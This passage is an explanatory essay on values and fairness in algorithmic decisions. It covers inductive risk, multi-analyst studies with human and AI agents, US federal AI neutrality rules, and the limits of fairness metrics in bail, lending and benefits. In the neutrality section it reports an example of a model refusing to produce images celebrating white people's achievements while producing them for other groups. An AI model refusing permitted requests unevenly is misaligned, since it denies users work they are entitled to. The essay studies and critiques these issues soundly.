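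Johnson also considers Jeffrey's reply on behalf of COMPAS. Its maker's guide for practitioners treats the score as an assessment that staff then interpret and act on, so perhaps the software only reports probabilities. Johnson responds that such scores do influence judges, drawing on Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000. Douglas holds that scientists must consider the effects of their statements because other people treat scientists as authorities. Most machine-learning systems also go further than COMPAS and automatically sort people or cases into categories, so even if a bare probability could be value-free, that would not make these systems value-free.

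Johnson also argues that apparently technical virtues, such as simplicity, can carry social assumptions. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for women and men. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity that treated men's bodies as the standard case.

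In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks some of this reasoning is too quick, because engineers also have reasons for their choices that concern accuracy rather than moral or political values. The Ambien case partly supports this objection. The simple assumption was false, so a researcher who cared only about the truth had a good reason to test women separately. But Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that acting on such reasons inevitably brings in other values too.

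### Twenty-nine answers to one question

Inductive risk concerns how much evidence is enough. Analysts also have to decide how to produce the evidence. In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) describes the dataset as containing two raters' assessments of each player's skin colour from a photograph, the number of red cards the player had received from each referee, and details such as height, position and league.

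The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 11 per cent lower than light-skinned players' odds to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31 per cent higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and this choice can change the result. As an invented example, suppose defenders get a red card in 2 per cent of games and attackers in 1 per cent, whatever their skin colour. If 60 per cent of dark-skinned players and 40 per cent of light-skinned players are defenders, the two groups' overall rates are 1.6 and 1.4 per cent. An analyst who compares all players finds a gap, but it disappears when they compare only players in the same position. Controlling for position seems right if the question is whether referees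 are prejudiced, but not if the question is which group gets more red cards.

The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences. The experiment therefore shows that honest and competent people can get noticeably different results from the same data, rather than that the teams found what they wanted to find. Someone who read only one team's report would not have known how much the results varied. The split between 20 and nine teams exaggerates the disagreement, because two similar estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

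### AI analysts

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with AI agents, which can produce thousands of analyses cheaply. On the referee data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 86 per cent of the agents' analyses leaned towards "yes", compared with 76 per cent of the human reports scored the same way.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the referee data, using AI agents built on four language models. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses as unsound. The remaining results still disagreed, and the researchers could shift them by changing the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while telling it to search for an analysis that supported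 the hypothesis had a large one. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instructions that pushed hardest for support than under the most sceptical ones. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the analyses done under the instructions that pushed hardest, compared with 23 per cent under neutral ones, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

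Beliefs mattered more in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). Assigning agents different personas led them to report conflicting conclusions that matched the personas' beliefs. On immigration data that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies. Perhaps immigration prompts more political reasoning than red cards do, or these personas were stronger than the ones Bertran and colleagues used.

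A user can also influence the result unintentionally by choosing a model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents studied the same records of stock trades. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model used one family of methods, while every agent running on its Opus model used another. Trading volume can reasonably be measured in dollars or in shares, but agents that used dollars found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that used shares found a decline of 4.6 per cent.

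### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Since July 2025, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has required the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and neutral. Under the order, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order argues that Americans will increasingly learn from AI and so need reliable answers, and that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. In one of its examples, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. In another, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. People of any political view could object to both, since the first is a factual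 error and the second treats matching requests differently.

Other parts of the order are harder to defend as neutral. It lists the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism among the problems. Researchers use evidence to debate how much these concepts explain. A government that classes the concepts themselves as ideology takes a side in that debate, as it would if it required every model to endorse them.

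In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts must let them drop a vendor that refuses to correct violations. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. The memo does not set a score that a model must reach, and it expires after two years unless the government extends it.

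The order also allows developers to build in ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. In practice, the rules rely heavily on disclosure, which is much easier to provide than neutrality.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral between political views. A position halfway between left and right is still a position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers also introduce biases. It is also unclear how anyone could confirm that a model was neutral, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions.

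They still think developers should aim for neutrality, because it can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. A model can:

- refuse a political question, which may deny people information they need
- give related facts without answering, which can frustrate users
- present every reasonable view, which means deciding which views are reasonable
- label its own answer as biased, which leaves the bias in place

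Developers can also make a model answer all users the same way, match each user with a model that shares their outlook, or disclose a model's overall leaning. The last approach is to have many models with different views, so that no single one dominates.

The argument rules out a completely neutral standpoint, but it doesn't rule out narrower tests. A model fails one such test if it writes a persuasive essay for one side of a debate and a weak one for the other. Both sides could accept this test even if they would never agree on what the centre is.

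Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tried to measure neutrality without defining the centre themselves. They asked 11 models to write ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages. They then calculated where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. If a model's neutral passages about immigration were closer to its favourable ones in Thai than in English, its neutral point differed between the two languages.

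The neutral point moved in similar ways for all the models. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12 per cent. But systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. The other 88 per cent was variation between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, and it came mostly from how the researchers worded the request. We can therefore learn very little about a model's position from one answer.

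Some of the language effect may come from how the prompts were translated. To check, the researchers compared prompts that used different synonyms in the same language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain the whole language effect only if it moved the neutral point much more than synonyms do.

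The study also used an AI judge to compare how well the models argued each side. The judge rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. Two other judges gave different totals but agreed on those topics. A vendor that tested paired prompts only in English could report good results to a federal agency and miss how the model behaves in Spanish. The study shows that the models are inconsistent, but it cannot show which language gives the right neutral point.

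### Weaker ideals

Rudner thought scientists should still pursue objectivity, which should mean, at least, being precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves and which others it might have involved. An agency could meet part of this standard by publishing how it weighed misses against false alarms when it set its threshold. If it treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, someone who thinks a miss is only twice as bad could then dispute that number.

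Listing the main decisions is not always enough. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) recorded 15 analytic decisions in a social science study. These decisions explained 22 per cent of the variation in estimates within a single run of OpenAI's Codex, 1 per cent within a single run of Anthropic's Claude Code and 2 per cent within human teams. Most of the remaining variation for Claude Code came from smaller details, such as how it prepared the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers who use AI analysts to publish their prompts as well as their code and data.

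Analysts can also check whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. An agency should flag a household with a 30 per cent risk if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. People who think a miss is three times as bad and people who think it is ten times as bad can agree on that household. They would disagree about one with a 15 per cent risk, where the threshold is about 5.7 times. An agency can use this check to identify which cases depend on the disputed judgement.

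The value of robustness checks depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. Bertran and colleagues told their most determined agents to pick checks that would reinforce the main conclusion. Agreeing on a detailed method in advance leaves less room for this kind of selection. When the researchers gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the referee study, the results clustered around that team's estimate.

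Outsiders also need to be able to challenge an analysis, and the final report may not be enough for that. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 78 per cent of the agents' reports passed review by a majority of human experts, although the reports reached opposing conclusions. The experts might have objected to more of them if they had seen the analyses the agents tried and left out. CNAF's published weights let anyone calculate how much a benefit adds to a household's score. A critic would also need the households' records to test whether a different label would have sent inspectors to different households, but the fund has good reason to keep those records private. An independent researcher with secure access could run that test and publish the totals.

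## Can a decision pass every fairness test and still be unjust?

Even if an independent researcher tested CNAF's choice of label, the result would not show whether the households CNAF flagged should have been inspected at all. Fairness metrics do not show this either, because they compare how often each group receives a decision without assessing whether anyone should receive it.

### A harsh penalty with equal error rates

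Suppose a city stops a household's benefits for a year if an algorithm predicts that the household will miss the deadline for reporting its income. Two groups have 1,000 households each, and in each group 100 would miss the deadline. In each group, the algorithm flags 90 of those 100, along with 10 households that would have reported on time.

Both groups therefore have a base rate of 10 per cent, a true positive rate of 90 per cent, a false positive rate of about 1 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. The tool satisfies demographic parity, equal error rates and equal precision. If it gives flagged households a score of 0.9 and everyone else a score of about 0.01, it is also calibrated.

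The families still have good reasons to complain. A year without benefits is far too harsh a penalty for a late form. The city also imposes it before anyone has missed the deadline, and 20 of the families would have reported on time. If the city sent flagged households a reminder instead, the tool would flag the same people and pass the same tests.

Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial for what they might do is controversial whatever their race, partly because it arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Fairness metrics compare how a court treats different groups, so they can't show that it treats everyone badly.

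People also care how an organisation treats them while it decides. Some employers have applicants answer set questions on video for software to score, or play a game that tests how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan thinks this demeans applicants and points out that there is little evidence such tools predict job performance. Employers mostly use them for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, so the burden falls mainly on people with lower incomes. An audit of one employer's tool would miss this, because it would compare only the applicants who took the test, not people applying for jobs that don't require one.

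### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of institutions such as courts and workplaces, and that researchers go wrong when they look for them in software alone. They describe five such mistakes, which they call traps.

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they analyze only a tool's output and not what people do with it. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but reject a third of them for the other, they detain 30 people per 100 in the first group and 20 in the second, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both.

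The portability trap is reusing a tool where conditions differ. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a US bail tool developed from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's thresholds were therefore badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people.

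The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Whether a decision is legal often depends on the reasons for it as well as its results. For example, an employer may be allowed to fire someone, but not because of their race. People also argue about what counts as discrimination and change their minds, which is harder once a developer has written one definition into code.

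The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Locking people up to prevent further crimes is only one of at least seven recognised reasons for punishment; others include rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score measures only dangerousness, so judges may start to give dangerousness more weight simply because it comes with a number.

Finally, designers fall into the solutionism trap when they start from a model and keep improving it without asking whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues recommend studying the institution first, especially where the stakes are high.

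Better research could avoid some of these traps. A court can test a tool on local cases before adopting it, and record what its judges do with each recommendation. The formalism trap is harder to avoid, because data can't settle what people ought to mean by fairness.

### Formal and substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) distinguishes formal fairness (treating like cases alike at the moment of decision) from substantive fairness (reducing the hierarchies between social groups).

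To show the difference, Green imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. Suppose the tool in the two-group example predicts new crimes before trial, and group A's base rate is higher because of past and present discrimination. A perfect tool would lead a court to detain 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Its error rates and precision would be equal across the groups, but in Green's view the detentions would punish group A for conditions that other people imposed on it.

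Green draws on several theories of justice, including the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's account of equal opportunity. Fishkin thinks too much depends on a few contests, such as college admissions, which people enter with very unequal preparation. A society could make these contests matter less by creating other routes to a good life. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow focus on the relations between social groups. They argue that dominant groups have arranged institutions and norms in ways that distribute goods unequally, so reformers should change those arrangements and not just the final decision.

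For bail, this could mean spending more on education, welfare and housing to reduce group A's base rate, and offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail. According to Green, several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending has not increased.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which is a slight exaggeration, because the metrics still conflict while base rates differ and tools are imperfect. But the reforms can make that conflict matter less. If a high score leads to a free bus ticket to court, for example, an unequal false positive rate does little harm. Some of the reforms are also slow. A court could start offering support quite quickly, but a judge deciding a case this afternoon cannot wait for better schools.

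### Correcting past wrongs

Some critics want institutions to go further and repair historical injustice. Green cites Davis, Williams and Yang, who proposed in 2021 that algorithms should aim for reparation instead of fairness. A lender following this idea might deliberately favour groups that banks once excluded. Green warns that such proposals would generally break US anti-discrimination law, because they give up measures such as equal precision in favour of other measures.

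It is also hard to say who should pay to remedy past injustice. In 2016 an investigation into Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the share of white residents whose neighbourhoods qualified was over double the share of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan suspects that segregation and income differences shaped the result, and thinks it unjust for the company to minimise costs in a way that perpetuates them. Even if he is right, it is unclear how much of a country's past injustice one retailer should remedy.

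Narayanan would leave such questions to democratic politics. Advocates for marginalised groups sometimes reply that democratic politics is too slow, and they have a point, since voters have often tolerated the injustice in question. Still, a scoring rule is an imprecise remedy for past discrimination. An adjusted lending threshold helps people who apply for loans, who may not be the people that discrimination hurt most.

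### Loans that lower credit scores

Lending more to a disadvantaged group can also backfire. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what happens to borrowers after they get a loan. Each borrower has a probability ρ of repaying. Repaying raises their credit score by some number of points, the gain, and defaulting lowers it by another, the penalty:

expected change = gain × ρ − penalty × (1 − ρ)

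To find the change in a group's average score, we add up the expected changes for the members who get a loan and divide by the size of the group.

In their simulations, the gain is 75 points and the penalty is 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if ρ is above 150/225, or two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times as much as it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money only when ρ is above four-fifths.

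Under the model's assumptions, a bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than a borrower does, because the bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. A bank that cares only about profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away people with a 70 or 75 per cent chance of repaying, who would benefit on average from a loan.

Suppose a small group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 40 per cent chance.

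| Loans to the small group | Who gets them | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Everyone at 90% | +10.5 |
| 50 | Everyone at 90% or 70% | +12.75 |
| 80 | The same 50, and 30 people at 40% | −5.25 |

The bank would choose to make 20 loans. Suppose it also serves a large group of 1,000, in which 800 people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 200 have a 40 per cent chance. Under demographic parity, the bank makes the most money by lending to 80 per cent of both groups, because its profits on the good loans in the large group outweigh its losses on the bad ones in the small group. The small group's average score then falls. Equal true positive rates would lower it slightly more, since the bank would make about 85 loans to the small group.

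Liu and colleagues prove that neither metric is always safer. They ran simulations using US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equalizing true positive rates or simply maximizing profit did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three policies lowered the average.

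The researchers modeled only one round of lending and assumed that refusing someone a loan does not affect their score. They chose the figures of 75 and 150 points for the simulation. A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare. A loan might pay for a car that lets someone take a better job, even if they later miss some payments. If the bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay, a metric that makes it lend more is less likely to do harm.

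Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, this would mean making 50 loans. If the bank earned £100 from each repaid loan and lost £400 on each default, the extra 30 loans would cost it about £1,500. This approach directly aims to help borrowers, but the lender needs to know how loans affect them, which is harder to learn than who repays.

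### When a prediction is the wrong basis for a decision

Wang and colleagues object to a whole category of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and the prediction is then used to make a decision about that person. They studied eight prominent examples, including a child-welfare tool, a life insurance tool and COMPAS, and identified seven recurring flaws. One is predicting a poor substitute for the real goal, as when a hospital used health costs in place of health needs.

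Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella won't affect the rain. But a college that offers tutoring wants to change whether students drop out. Suppose it has one place left. One student has a 60 per cent chance of dropping out to start a company, and tutoring would make no difference. Another has a 40 per cent chance because of trouble with maths, and tutoring would halve it. A college that ranks students by risk gives the place to the first student, even though tutoring would only help the second. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Narayanan, Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of methods for estimating what an intervention would change.

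Predictions about people are also often weak. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. A formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The health-technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. Epic said that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the tool would rank the first as higher risk at least 76 per cent of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

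Since mistakes are inevitable, people need a way to contest them. Wang and colleagues think this requires an explanation of the decision, access to the data behind it and an accessible process for correcting errors. None of the eight systems seemed to offer all three satisfactorily. For example, errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants cannot challenge or correct the information COMPAS uses.

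Proper appeals take a lot of staff time, which helps explain why organisations resist them. Suppose the benefits tool saves the city 600 hours a year and flags 200 households. If half of them appeal and each appeal takes six hours, the appeals use up all the time the tool saved.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before deployment. This is a reasonable demand when a government can jail people or cut off their income. The evidence for applying it to all such systems is weaker. The researchers chose the eight systems because they were consequential, and much of the evidence is partial or circumstantial, including all seven ratings for the life insurance tool. They accept that low-stakes uses, such as a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, need less justification. In the abstract of the journal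 version, Wang and colleagues (2024) no longer call the systems "presumptively illegitimate" and instead write that the systems fail on their own terms.

### The case for using an algorithm

An organisation that rejects an algorithm still has to decide another way, and the alternatives have serious faults. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Two judges can treat the same defendant differently, and neither has to state exactly what they are trying to achieve. Fixed rules are more consistent, but officials seldom test whether they work, and interest groups can lobby for rules that favour their members.

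Defenders of algorithms also have evidence of what better predictions might achieve. In 2018 Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others compared judges' bail decisions with a predictive model. In their simulations, quoted by Narayanan, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce pretrial jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In either case, racial disparities could also fall. The people spared jail would have had good reason to prefer the model to a judge, even if they thought the whole bail system was unjust.

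An algorithm can also make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can run thousands of cases through a program, or compare its scores with later outcomes, but cannot do the same with a judge's private reasoning. Amsterdam found its caseworkers' bias by testing them the same way it tested its model. Organisations have sometimes acted on such evidence. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding gender bias in it, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

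Building a model also forces an organisation to decide how much it values competing goals. Green quotes the argument that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles". The public can dispute these judgments if the organisation publishes them.

### What officials do with the scores

The critics' best reply is that simulated gains depend on how officials use the tool. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although within each county releases rose by similar amounts for both. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

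Suppose, for example, that rural judges release an extra 20 of every 100 defendants and urban judges an extra 5. If 80 per cent of white defendants and 20 per cent of Black defendants appear in rural courts, an extra 17 of every 100 white defendants go free, compared with 8 of every 100 Black defendants. This gap can arise even if neither the tool nor any individual judge treats the races differently.

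Judges also override scores, sometimes for good reasons. Narayanan cites research finding that they often do so because of moral considerations the tool's designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In another study, 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently using information it lacked. This finding supports leaving judges some discretion, but also suggests that most overrides do not improve predictions.

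A more basic objection concerns the harm detention does to defendants. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even short periods in jail were so bad that the researchers concluded no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Answers to a hypothetical question are uncertain evidence of what people would really choose. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, courts should detain far fewer people, and equalising the errors among those they detain is secondary.

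The field studies that Narayanan cites date from 2017 to 2024, and those on risk scores mostly concern bail. They show that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in practice, but we cannot infer from them how newer tools will work in welfare offices or hospitals.

### Making a decision more just

A decision can become more just without becoming fully just. One reasonable standard is that a change should remove or weaken someone's legitimate complaint without giving anyone else a complaint at least as serious. In the benefits example, a hearing before the city stops payments would protect many of the 20 families who would have reported on time. Shortening the penalty from a year to a week would help everyone the tool flags. Neither change would help a family whose benefits were already too low to live on.

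The bail simulation would meet this standard if courts could achieve the same results in practice, since fewer people would go to jail and the number of crime victims would not rise. Repairing the two-group tool would fail the standard wherever being flagged is a burden, because the repair wrongly flagged more people and helped nobody.

People will disagree about which complaints are legitimate, so an organisation needs to hear from those it affects. Narayanan wants the goals of an automated system to reflect a compromise between the people with a stake in it. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it or is harmed by its errors, and who can contest the result. They also want affected communities to influence a system's goals before an organisation deploys it, while it is still easy to choose something else.

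Instead of buying a predictive model, a city could spend the money on helping more people. Suppose it has £100,000 for households in difficulty, and helping each one costs £500. With a simple eligibility rule, it can help 200 households, of which 60 per cent, or 120, need the help. A predictive model costs £30,000, which leaves enough to help 140. If 80 per cent of those households need the help, the city reaches 112 households in need, fewer than with the simple rule. To reach more with the model, over about 86 per cent of the households it selects would have to need help.
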